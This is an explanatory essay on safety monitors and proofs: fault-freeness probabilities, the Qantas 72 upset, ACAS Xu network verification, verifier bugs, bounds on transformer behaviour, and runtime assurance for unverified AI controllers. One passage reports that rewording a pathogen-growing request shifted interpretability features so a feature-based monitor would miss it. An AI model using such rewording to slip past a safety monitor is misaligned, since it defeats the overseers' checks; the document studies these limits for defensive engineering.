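Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, considers how small a pnp a formal proof can justify. The largest concern is that engineers have written the specification or the assumptions incorrectly, and Rushby thinks careful checking could reduce the probability of this to about 10⁻⁴. The next is a mismatch between the proof and the running program, where testing and scrutiny might support a similar figure. The last is a fault in the proof tool, at 10⁻⁵ or less. Together these come to about 2 × 10⁻⁴, more than seven times the limit in the example.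 Rushby leaves open whether anyone could credibly claim a pnp of 10⁻⁶.

Even this total is too low for a decision about removal. Rushby leaves out the possibility that the safety requirements themselves are wrong, because such an error would call the whole system into question, not just its software. Yet Rushby, like Leveson, says that wrong requirements appear to be the main source of failure. A monitor that measures actual harm might catch such an error, so *q* has to include that possibility. The figure for proof tools is also out of date. In 2009 Rushby knew of no false theorem that a major verification system had accepted and that was then used elsewhere, but in July 2026 two proof checkers accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

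Direct evidence would have to come from other programs. By the rule for failure-free trials, supporting a *q* of 0.000028 with 95% confidence would take about 108,000 comparable verified programs, none ever found to have a critical fault. Only a handful of verified systems have long public records, and seL4, probably the best of them, had a bug that could crash a verified configuration. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. They suggest that values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible, and use the cautious end of that range in their example. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposed testing the underlying theory by experiment, so the theory still lacked experimental support two years after the 2012 paper.

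A developer does not need to know *q* separately, because the rule depends only on the product *q* × *f*. In the example, the product must be below about 2.8 × 10⁻⁹, which would take about a billion failure-free trials to show by testing alone. Combining testing with the proof is more practical. About 30,000 failure-free trials can support an *f* of 10⁻⁴, and the proof then has to support a *q* below about 2.8 × 10⁻⁵.

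Aircraft software shows how hard it is to separate the contributions of certification and testing to reliability. Such software has to meet a target of about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and Rushby says that no airliner has crashed because of its software. Rushby's slides offer two explanations. Certification may produce software with a pnp below 10⁻⁹. Or, since there have been several serious incidents, the true failure rate may be nearer 10⁻⁷, with certification providing a pnp of 10⁻⁴ and extensive testing the other factor of 10⁻³. Rushby does not know which is right. If specialists cannot separate these contributions after decades of flying, a developer with a new system should not expect to justify a *q* of 0.000028. With a loss of $10,000, however, the limit on *q* is 0.028, which a thorough proof of a simple program could plausibly meet.

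### When the monitor causes the harm

Under the rule, a monitor's false alarms count against it, and they can be far more serious than a nuisance. Littlewood and Rushby distinguish failures of omission, where a protection system does not act when it should, from failures of commission, where it acts when it should not. Either channel at Sizewell B can shut the reactor down, so adding the second makes a missed shutdown less likely but an unnecessary one more likely. An unnecessary shutdown can also happen at any time, whereas a shutdown can be missed only in a real emergency.

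For aircraft, they analyse a complex system with a simple monitor that can shut it down or raise an alarm. The risk has two parts:

risk ≤ (cost of a missed failure × rate of missed failures) + (cost of a false alarm × rate of false alarms)

A monitor with a pnp of 10⁻³ already greatly reduces the risk of a missed failure, because a failure is missed only if both parts go wrong. The monitor can raise a false alarm on its own, so if false alarms are dangerous, it may need a pnp of 10⁻⁶ for the faults that cause them, unless testing shows that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise one.

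A monitor that works perfectly can still do harm if it checks the wrong thing. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were struggling to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor that treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data had triggered a reset, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. Ariane 5's computers similarly shut down after wrongly treating an overflow as a hardware failure.

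Suppressing false alarms can also suppress real warnings. In February 2005 two of the four engines on an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fault had kept a computer's commands from reaching the fuel pumps. A separate monitor detected the low level, but the warning system ignored its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms, and would themselves have monitored how the fuel was distributed between the tanks. That would have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

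### The 2008 accident near Learmonth

On 7 October 2008, a monitor caused an accident that injured more than a hundred people on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth. The aircraft's flight computers monitor its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the angle becomes too large, the computers push the nose down to prevent a stall, in which the wing loses lift. At 37,000 feet, one of the three units that supply this angle began sending false values, and two minutes later the computers responded by pushing the nose down.

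According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the first command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone not wearing a seatbelt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

The computers had a defence against bad data. They normally used the average of the first two units' readings. If either reading was too far from the middle value of all three, they ignored both and kept the last good average for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next readings without comparing them. The computers stopped using any unit that stayed wrong for more than a second, but this one sent short spikes, and a second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended. ATSB describes simulations that reproduced the first dive with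 a false reading of 50.6 degrees and a true one of 2.3, which averaged about 26. Two protective functions responded together and moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10 degrees. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

Redundancy did not help, because all three main flight computers ran the same software. Each computer also compared two internal calculations, and after the first dive a mismatch took the first computer out of command. Another took over, and the aircraft dived again less than three minutes after the first dive. During the second dive, further mismatches switched the aircraft to a mode without stall protection. The switch limited the elevator movement to about 6 degrees, so the monitor that compared calculations reduced the harm by disabling the stall protection monitor.

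Airbus developed the system in 1991 and 1992 using peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations, none of which revealed the flaw. The flaw caused a dive only once in more than 28 million flight hours. The ATSB found that this rate was acceptable under the certification rules for an event of this severity. The designers had also restricted the protection below 500 feet, where it acted only if a high reading lasted two seconds, longer than spikes of this kind could last.

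One such accident in 28 million hours is weak evidence for removing stall protection, since a real stall can destroy an aircraft. But the removal rule should count this kind of harm as a cost of the monitor, and rare accidents can outweigh everyday expenses. If the monitor in the invented example caused a $10 million accident once in every 10 million demands, that would add $1 to its cost of $0.025 per demand. The limit on *q* would rise from 0.000028 to about 0.0011, which is within the range that Littlewood and Rushby consider credible.

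Repairing a monitor can be better than keeping it unchanged or removing it. Airbus kept the protection but redesigned the algorithm so that false data from any one of the three units could no longer affect it (ATSB, *Safety issue*, 2011).

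## Proofs about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

Aviation standards require coverage measurements for tested code, but these measurements reveal little about a neural network. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, notes that tests reach full coverage of a network too easily, and that its layers and weights do not correspond to particular requirements. Cofer lists formal proof among the alternatives.

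A model-level guarantee is an assurance about an AI model itself rather than the deployed system around it. For a neural network, it usually has the form "for every input within these limits, the output meets this condition". Since 2017, researchers have used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, as a standard test case for such guarantees.

### From a lookup table to 45 networks

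ACAS Xu advises an aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. The choice depends on the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

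ACAS Xu originally looked up the best advisory in a table. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the table needed more than 2 GB of memory, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to imitate it, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Together the networks need less than 3 MB.

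Each network takes the remaining five quantities and calculates a score for each advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The networks each have 300 hidden units in six layers. Each unit adds up weighted values from the previous layer and outputs the sum if it is positive or zero if it is negative, a rule called ReLU.

Engineers had previously tested collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider this insufficient for the networks, because a wrong advisory could occur at an input between the tested ones.

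### How Reluplex searches for a violation

To prove a property, the Reluplex verifier searches for an input that violates it. If the search rules out every possibility, the property holds.

The difficulty comes from the ReLU rule. If an engineer knew which units were active (passing on a positive sum) and which were inactive (passing on zero), the network would reduce to linear equations that the standard simplex method could solve. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

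Reluplex avoids most of these combinations by postponing the choice. It begins with values that satisfy the linear equations but may break the ReLU rule at some units, and corrects those units one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one with a unit active and one with it inactive, only after correcting that unit five times. It also narrows the range of values each unit can take, and a unit that can no longer be negative needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

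They illustrate the method with a network of two hidden units, *a* and *b*. Their equations amount to

*a* = max(0, *x*), *b* = max(0, −*x*), *y* = *a* + *b*

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that *y* is never above 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1. The simplest approach is to work out a range for each unit. Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because *a* and *b* can never both be 1.

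Splitting on *a* solves the problem. If *x* is zero or more, then *a* = *x* and *b* = 0, so *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is below zero, then *a* = 0 and *b* = −*x*, so *y* = −*x*, which is also at most 1. The split on *a* also determined the case for *b*, so there were two cases to check instead of four.

The leading verifiers today rely on a faster technique, which replaces each unit with straight lines that bound it from above and below. For *x* between −1 and 1, *a* is never above (*x* + 1)/2 and *b* is never above (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two gives

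*y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 + (1 − *x*)/2 = 1

which proves the property without any split. In larger networks the lines fit less well, and verifiers combine them with splitting.

Katz and colleagues say this small network's output always equals its input. Under their equations, that is true only when the input *x* is zero or more, since an input of −1 produces an output of 1. The mistake does not affect their example, which uses only inputs from 0 to 1, but it shows how easily even experts can claim a property for too wide a range.

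### Results for ten properties

One property Katz and colleagues tested is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. To check this, a verifier needs exact limits for "straight ahead" and "approaching."

| Quantity | Limits |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder | Within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead |
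| Intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own | At least 3.10 radians, or almost exactly opposite |
| Aircraft's own speed | At least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | At least 960 feet per second |
| Required output | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score |

Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks tested, in just under eight hours altogether. The tests excluded the three networks for cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft would not lose vertical separation for at least 60 seconds.

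The researchers ran 171 checks across ten properties, which produced 130 proofs, 36 violations and five timeouts. Thirty-five of the violations were of a single property, which requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may score "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, so the fault was in the specification rather than the networks.

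The other violation was a real error. When the vertical separation was large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network should have advised "weak left" or "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which the network advised neither and disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining the network.

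### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most verifiers model networks with exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, because the sum is rounded back to 16,777,216. Subtracting first gives 1. A network adds many numbers, and different software may add them in a different order. When two advisories have almost equal scores, a small rounding difference could change which one the system issues.

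In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that an attacker could exploit this. They searched for and found inputs that a network misclassified even though a verifier had reported that no such inputs existed.

Reluplex also rounds its own calculations, because exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. It periodically measures the accumulated error and recalculates its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the result but do not guarantee that it is correct. The 2017 ACAS Xu proofs were therefore weaker than the machine-checked proofs behind seL4 or CompCert.

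Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, an annual comparison of verifiers on the same problems, that eight of 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. Among those eight, the number of such errors ranged from one for α,β-CROWN, the winner, to 955 for Agate, which had a last-minute bug in the code that reports counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

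These totals do not separate false alarms from false proofs, and only a false proof could lead someone to remove a monitor they need. False proofs are also harder to detect, because the organisers seldom know the right answer in advance and usually discover a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. To help detect them, designers built some of the competition's problems so that the answers are known, and gave others counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find.

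*Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) explains that mistakes are easy to make because a verifier's rule for bounding an operation has to be correct for infinitely many sets of values, each of which may contain infinitely many points. Some researchers have begun to build verifiers whose proofs a separate program can check, as Lean's kernel does. The competition's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

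### Correct advisories and safe encounters

A proof about a network applies to the inputs the network receives, which may differ from the true values. If a sensor reports an approaching intruder at 1,900 feet when it is at 1,700, the head-on property no longer applies.

Proofs of local robustness can cover small input errors by showing that the advisory stays the same for every input within a certain distance of a chosen point. Katz and colleagues tested five points on one network. At one of them, the advisory was stable for changes of up to 0.025 in each input but not for changes of 0.05. They could prove robustness for all inputs at once only on smaller networks.

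Sensor errors can be much larger than this. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, simulated a car turning into low sun. Glare saturated the camera for about 1.5 seconds, and the car's pedestrian detector missed a nearby person for 12 frames in a row. A proof about slight changes to each pixel would not cover such an image.

Even with perfect sensors, a correct advisory may not prevent a collision. The head-on property covers aircraft that approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more from at most 1,800 feet away, so they would meet in less than a second. A strong turn started at that distance would move the advised aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. Whether they collide depends mostly on the advisories that aircraft received earlier, how quickly it followed them and what the intruder did.

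Katz and colleagues left open whether following the networks' advisories avoids collisions. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed whole encounters with the early networks and found some that ended in a collision. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flew straight. The aircraft could therefore collide even if all the proofs about individual advisories were correct.

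Cofer describes a similar analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network, using Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. The network always turned the aircraft away, as it should, when the intruder was flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but it did not always do so when the intruder was flying towards the aircraft at the minimum distance. Such results are one reason engineers wrap networks like these in a runtime monitor.

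### Larger and harder networks

Verifiers have improved a lot since 2017. Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove one ACAS Xu property for 41 networks and ran out of time on four others. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems in less than two minutes each. They proved the property in 139 problems and found violations in 47, but at least 35 of the violations concern the property whose violations the researchers had accepted.

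The competition has grown. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets, and the winner solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%.

The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters (the numbers set during training), compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty because the number of inputs that can vary also matters. In some of the large classifier's problems, only one pixel can change. Another set of problems, for mid-sized classifiers, was designed to include cases that the leading verifier had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. The winner solved 38 of those 60 problems.

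The competition also includes vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, but these have only about 70,000 parameters. Their designers reduced the number of layers and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. The resulting networks classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but the accuracy they can prove may still be much lower than the accuracy they measure. One image classifier trained this way was right on 84% of ordinary test images, but the verifier could prove that it would stay right on only 66% of the test images if every pixel could change by up to 2/255 of its range. When the developers trained the same design for changes four times as large, the figures were 57% and 35%.

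Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard methods must fit all their data on one graphics processor. They adapt techniques from training large models to spread the data over several. This lets larger networks fit in memory, but splitting is still needed.

### Partial proofs about language models

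A universal claim about a language model has to cover every text in some defined set. The set of all ten-token prompts contains about 10⁴⁷ prompts if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words). *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that nobody can check such a set one prompt at a time. A practical proof needs a set whose structure the verifier can exploit, such as all texts that follow a certain grammar.

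Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that understanding how a model works can shorten a proof. They trained 151 very small, single-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 17 million possible lists, so they could run each model on all of them and establish an average accuracy of 99.92%.

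They then studied the models' internal calculations and found that the models gave the most weight to the largest number and copied it, and that the order of the numbers hardly mattered. They therefore needed to check only lists with at most three different numbers and could assume the worst about the others. The new proof took about four million times less computation and guaranteed 95% accuracy. A still shorter proof guaranteed only 70%.

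The bounds became weaker because the researchers could not explain everything the models did. A proof must use the worst case for each unexplained part, and these worst cases add up even if the parts have little effect in practice. In a large model with many unexplained parts, the guaranteed accuracy could be too low to be useful.

Researchers have proved some narrow properties of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports proven bounds on how the model's first two layers distribute attention among the words of a text, for small regions around a few sample inputs. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, converts explanations of a transformer's internal circuits into claims that a solver can check, but each claim covers only a limited task. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer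 Verification*, derive tighter bounds and use them to verify many cases that earlier methods could not.

Researchers often interpret a language model through a simpler replacement network whose features have readable labels, and a safety monitor could use these labels to detect dangerous requests. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives an example in which rewording a request changed the main features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture, so a monitor that relied on them would have let the request through.

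Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far a replacement network can differ from the GPT-2 layer it represents when someone swaps words for synonyms. Special training reduced the proven limit for one layer by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive a rewording. They analysed each layer separately because verifiers could not yet handle the full model.

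### Honesty, harmlessness and narrower properties

Faster verifiers would not be enough to prove that a language model is honest or harmless, because there is no agreed formal specification of either property. Gross and colleagues' method works with any measure of performance, but someone has to express it as a formula. This was relatively easy for ACAS Xu because the network receives five physical quantities and produces five scores, and the lookup table provides a reference for the right answer.

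A specification of honesty would have to compare what a model writes with what it treats as true, and researchers haven't agreed on how to define or measure the latter. Whether a text causes harm depends on who reads it and what they do with it. The same facts about morphine doses could help a nurse treat a patient or help someone poison one. Proving a whole AI system safe therefore requires a way to specify properties like these, as well as proof methods that scale to such systems.

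One way around this is to define harmless text as text that a particular classifier labels harmless. A proof would then show only that the model's outputs receive that label, which may be wrong.

Much simpler requirements can also have gaps. Yang and Wang replaced "detect pedestrians reliably" with a precise rule that the detector's confidence must stay above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames within 30 metres. A monitor for this rule caught 29 of 31 failures in simulation. In the other two, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, which the rule did not forbid.

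The 2026 competition includes a narrow substitute for two chatbot safety properties. One small network identifies questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and another deals with medical questions that could lead to harmful advice. A language model turns each sentence into numbers, which the researchers reduce to 30. They generate rewordings of a sentence and find the smallest box in this 30-dimensional space that contains them all. The verifier must prove that the small network gives every point in the box the same label. A proof does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box, mistakes in turning sentences into numbers, or the chatbot's reply.

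Narrow properties can still be worth proving. Attempts to prove them revealed an error in an ACAS Xu network and unexpected behaviour in Boeing's network, and developers can correct such faults before anyone flies with the system. Cofer argues that small networks with a few numerical inputs could meet even the strictest aviation standards, but that networks that process images cannot yet. Many of these small networks only save memory or computing time, so engineers can also return to the method the networks replaced.

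A proof is especially useful when the equivalent monitor would need a lot of computing resources. An obvious monitor for ACAS Xu would compare each advisory with the original table, but storing the table would take the 2 GB that the networks were meant to save. If a verifier that accounts for rounding proves the head-on property, this comparison is no longer needed to rule out "clear of conflict" in that region. The proof does not replace a monitor that uses its own sensor to measure the distance between the aircraft, because it covers neither sensor errors nor turns that begin too late.

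## Verified monitors for aircraft with unverified AI

Proofs about a neural network cover only a small part of what can go wrong in flight, so aircraft engineers often prove properties of the parts around it instead. In this design, called runtime assurance, a simple monitor watches the aircraft and hands control to a trusted fallback before the AI can cause an accident. The AI can make mistakes without endangering the aircraft, provided the monitor and the fallback work. In the terms used for Sizewell B, the monitor and fallback together are the simple channel that might be perfect.

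The static assurance in this case is a proof that the AI, the monitor and the fallback are safe together. The proof assumes almost nothing about the AI, so it would no longer hold if a developer removed the monitor.

### The Simplex architecture

The most common form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) traces the name to a 1998 paper on control systems. An appendix to *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (ASTM International, 2021) describes a good example, a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground.

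An advanced controller normally flies the aircraft. It performs better than the fallback, but nobody has verified it to the standard its job requires. It could be a neural network, but in this example it is the pilot, who may become disoriented or pass out.

The monitor repeatedly measures the aircraft's position, speed and bank angle. It predicts one or more escape paths and compares them with a digital map of the terrain. When the aircraft is about to lose the margin it needs to escape, a switch passes control to the fallback, an autopilot that flies the escape manoeuvre. The monitor keeps checking during the escape and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain.

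The US Air Force put such a system on its F-16 fighters in 2014. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed the student three times to recover. Around the time of the third call, the system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

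### Switching early enough

A monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent an accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no fallback can save.

Suppose an unverified AI is driving a car at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The AI can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the fallback brakes at 5 m/s², and the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds. If a check succeeds, the AI keeps control for another 0.1 seconds and might spend all of it accelerating. In that time the car travels

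20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m

and reaches 20.2 m/s. Braking from that speed takes

20.2² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40.8 m

The monitor may therefore leave the AI in control only if the obstacle is at least 42.8 m away. Stopping from 20 m/s takes 40 m, so an engineer who forgot the delay might choose 40 m as the limit. The car could then hit the obstacle at about 5 m/s.

Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, proved a general rule for such systems at NASA, using a proof assistant called PVS. The rule reduces the safety of the whole system to three claims. For the car, they are:

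- At the start, the car has not hit anything, and either the switching condition holds or there is enough room to brake.
- If the AI drives for up to 0.1 seconds after a successful check, the car still has not hit anything, and either the condition still holds or there is enough room to brake from the new speed.
- Whenever there is enough room to brake, the fallback stops the car in time.

The distance of 42.8 m makes the second claim true, because it leaves 40.8 m after the worst possible 0.1 seconds. The proof needs only one fact about the AI, the limit on its acceleration, which the engine can guarantee, so developers can retrain or replace the AI without repeating the proof. Working through the proof can also reveal requirements the designers missed. Slagel and colleagues did not discover how often the monitor in their own braking example had to check until they tried to prove the system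 safe.

The same team applied the rule to drones. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, consider a drone that has to pass another one coming straight towards it, always keeping at least a distance *D* away. The fallback moves the drone sideways with acceleration *A*, so it needs √(2*D*/*A*) seconds to move far enough. If neither drone flies faster than *V* and the monitor checks every *τ* seconds, the AI may stay in control only while the gap is larger than

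*D* + 2*V* × (*τ* + √(2*D*/*A*))

With a separation of 50 m, a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², a top speed of 10 m/s and a check every half second, the limit is 50 + 20 × 5.5 = 160 m. The manoeuvre and the delay account for more than two-thirds of this distance.

Returning control safely requires a fourth claim, that the switching condition is true whenever the monitor hands control back to the AI. In the drone example, the AI gets control back once the other drone is more than *D* behind. The team also proved a rule for showing that the fallback can restore the switching condition after a violation. The rule establishes only that some possible run of the system recovers, so a drone might stay under the fallback's control indefinitely.

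Some monitors compare the aircraft's state with a safe region calculated in advance. Others, like the one on the F-16, simulate the escape again at each check. According to Hobbs and colleagues, calculating the region can be intractable for a complicated aircraft, while a simulated escape becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

### ASTM F3269-21

The ASTM standard, F3269-21, is a guide to designing such systems, mainly for drones. It adds one component to the Simplex design, an input manager that checks sensor data before the monitor or the fallback uses it. The input manager might reject a compass reading above 360 degrees or compare readings from several sensors.

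Designers must work out the system's coverage, meaning all the conditions in which a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a fallback can keep the aircraft safe, and make sure the system operates only within it. If a drone's monitor needs GPS and its fallback needs 50 m of height, the AI must not fly the drone under a bridge. Designers must also account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and provide a way to detect failures of the monitor and the fallback.

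Assuring these components can be expensive. Nagarajan and colleagues, who include the chair of the group that drafted the standard, explain that the monitor and the fallback need the same level of assurance as the function they protect. If an error by the AI could destroy the aircraft, both need the highest level. The standard lets developers use evidence other than a formal proof if it is rigorous enough. In return for this work, developers can update the AI after certification with few changes to the approval.

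ASTM International also warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed AI. Hobbs and colleagues go further and advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would do the job, or where engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. A monitor adds cost, more parts that can fail and more openings for attackers. Their advice is close to a rule for removing monitors, but no large neural network meets its standard.

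### A taxiing aircraft with a badly trained network

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents a demonstration that Collins Aerospace built on Deep Taxi, a Boeing platform for autonomous taxiing. A neural network estimated the position of the runway or taxiway centreline from camera images, and the aircraft steered by that estimate.

Three monitors estimated how far the aircraft was from the centreline without using the network. The preferred one calculated the distance from GPS velocity. If GPS was unavailable or less accurate, the system used a conventional image-processing program, and if both were unavailable, it used measurements of acceleration. Another monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the network's training data, which helped determine when normal taxiing could resume.

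The system could tell the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to correct itself, which reduces unnecessary stops on a runway. Collins used formal specifications to generate the software that chose between monitors and commands, with a proof that the software was correct.

To provoke unsafe behaviour, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer reports no figures for how far the aircraft strayed or how often the monitors stopped it needlessly, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how reliable it is.

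The three monitors were also not fully independent. The image-processing program could correct the position used by the GPS monitor, and the acceleration monitor started from the better of the other two estimates. A wrong estimate from the images could therefore have affected all three.

### ModelPlex and the wet road

The proof for the braking car assumes that the fallback can brake at 5 m/s². On a wet road it might manage only 3 m/s², and stopping from 20 m/s then takes 20² ÷ (2 × 3) = 66.7 m. If the monitor hands control to the fallback at the last permitted moment, with 40.8 m left, the car hits the obstacle at nearly 13 m/s. The proof is valid, but its assumption about braking is false in this case, and only a measurement taken in operation can reveal this.

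*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) shows how to derive such measurements from the model that engineers have proved safe. It tests whether any run of the model could lead from the state measured before a control cycle to the state measured after it. Running this test directly would be too slow for a moving vehicle, so a theorem prover converts it beforehand into a formula that needs only arithmetic and comparisons.

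The model predicts that full braking slows the car by 0.5 m/s in each 0.1-second cycle. On the wet road, the car slows by only 0.3 m/s per cycle. A formula derived from the model would detect the difference after one cycle if the sensors were accurate enough.

ModelPlex produces three kinds of assumption monitor. A model monitor makes the comparison just described. A controller monitor checks whether the model allows the AI's latest command, and replaces the command with a safe one if not. A prediction monitor checks whether the command would still be safe if the real system differed from the model by up to a stated amount.

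Mitsch and Platzer tested the first two in a simulation of a water tank that must not overflow. Four seconds into the run, the controller chose an unsafe inflow, and the controller monitor drained the tank instead. Eight seconds later, a little extra water began to flow in. The controller monitor could not detect this, because the controller's commands were all permitted. The model monitor detected it at the next check, two seconds later, and the fallback kept the tank from overflowing.

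They also generated controller monitors for models of a cruise control system, a speed limiter and a mobile robot. The formulas contained between 78 and 163 operations, few enough for an ordinary processor to evaluate many times a second, so checking a proof's assumptions takes very little computing power for these systems.

A model monitor may still detect the problem too late. Gentle driving reveals little about how well a car can brake in an emergency, so on the wet road the monitor might first detect the weak brakes when the fallback is already using them, with no second fallback available. Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee safety only if the difference between the model and reality has a known limit. Without that limit, their monitors still give a warning, but the fallback cannot guarantee safety.

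An engineer could assume from the start that braking may be as weak as 3 m/s². The safe distance would then be 70.0 m, and on a dry road the fallback would take control from the AI 27 m earlier than necessary. The engineer could instead use an assumption monitor, which is most useful when it can test the assumption while there is still time to respond. It could measure the road's grip before the fallback has to rely on it, perhaps with a brief test of the brakes, so that the longer distance applies only when the road is slippery.

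### Where the design stops working

Every version of this design needs a safe fallback. A car can stop, a helicopter can land, an aeroplane can circle and a spacecraft can move to a safe orbit. Some of these are safe only for a while, since an aeroplane that circles too long runs out of fuel. Others are safe only in certain places, since an aircraft that halts on a runway may be in another's path. A rocket during launch, such as Ariane 5, has almost no safe fallback.

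Sensors are a common weakness, as they were for the ACAS Xu proofs. If the monitor uses the same camera as the AI, low sun may blind both. A monitor that acts on false readings can also cause an accident itself, as on Qantas flight 72. The input manager in the ASTM standard reduces this risk, but it can detect false readings by comparing sensors only if there are several and they do not all fail in the same way.

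Pilots dislike monitors that take control needlessly. A ground collision system is a nuisance if it interrupts low flying too early, but if it waits too long, small errors can become fatal. Near the limit, control may also switch rapidly back and forth, which wears out machinery and jolts passengers. One remedy is to make the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away. Another is to adjust the AI's commands gradually as the aircraft approaches the limit, instead of replacing them all at once.

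A verified monitor works only if engineers can write the hazard as a condition on something they can measure, and this is the hardest limit to overcome. They can measure height above the ground, but not whether a child is about to run into the road. Cofer asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they can, because GPS provides a separate way to find the centreline. A monitor that had to recognise pedestrians would have to solve the same problem as the AI, and would probably need an unverified network of its own.

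### Runtime assurance for language-model agents

The design can control software written by strangers if the hazard is physical. Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory that lets people submit programs over the internet to drive its small robots. Checking every program in advance would take too long, so the laboratory treats them all as black boxes and adjusts their commands just enough to prevent collisions.

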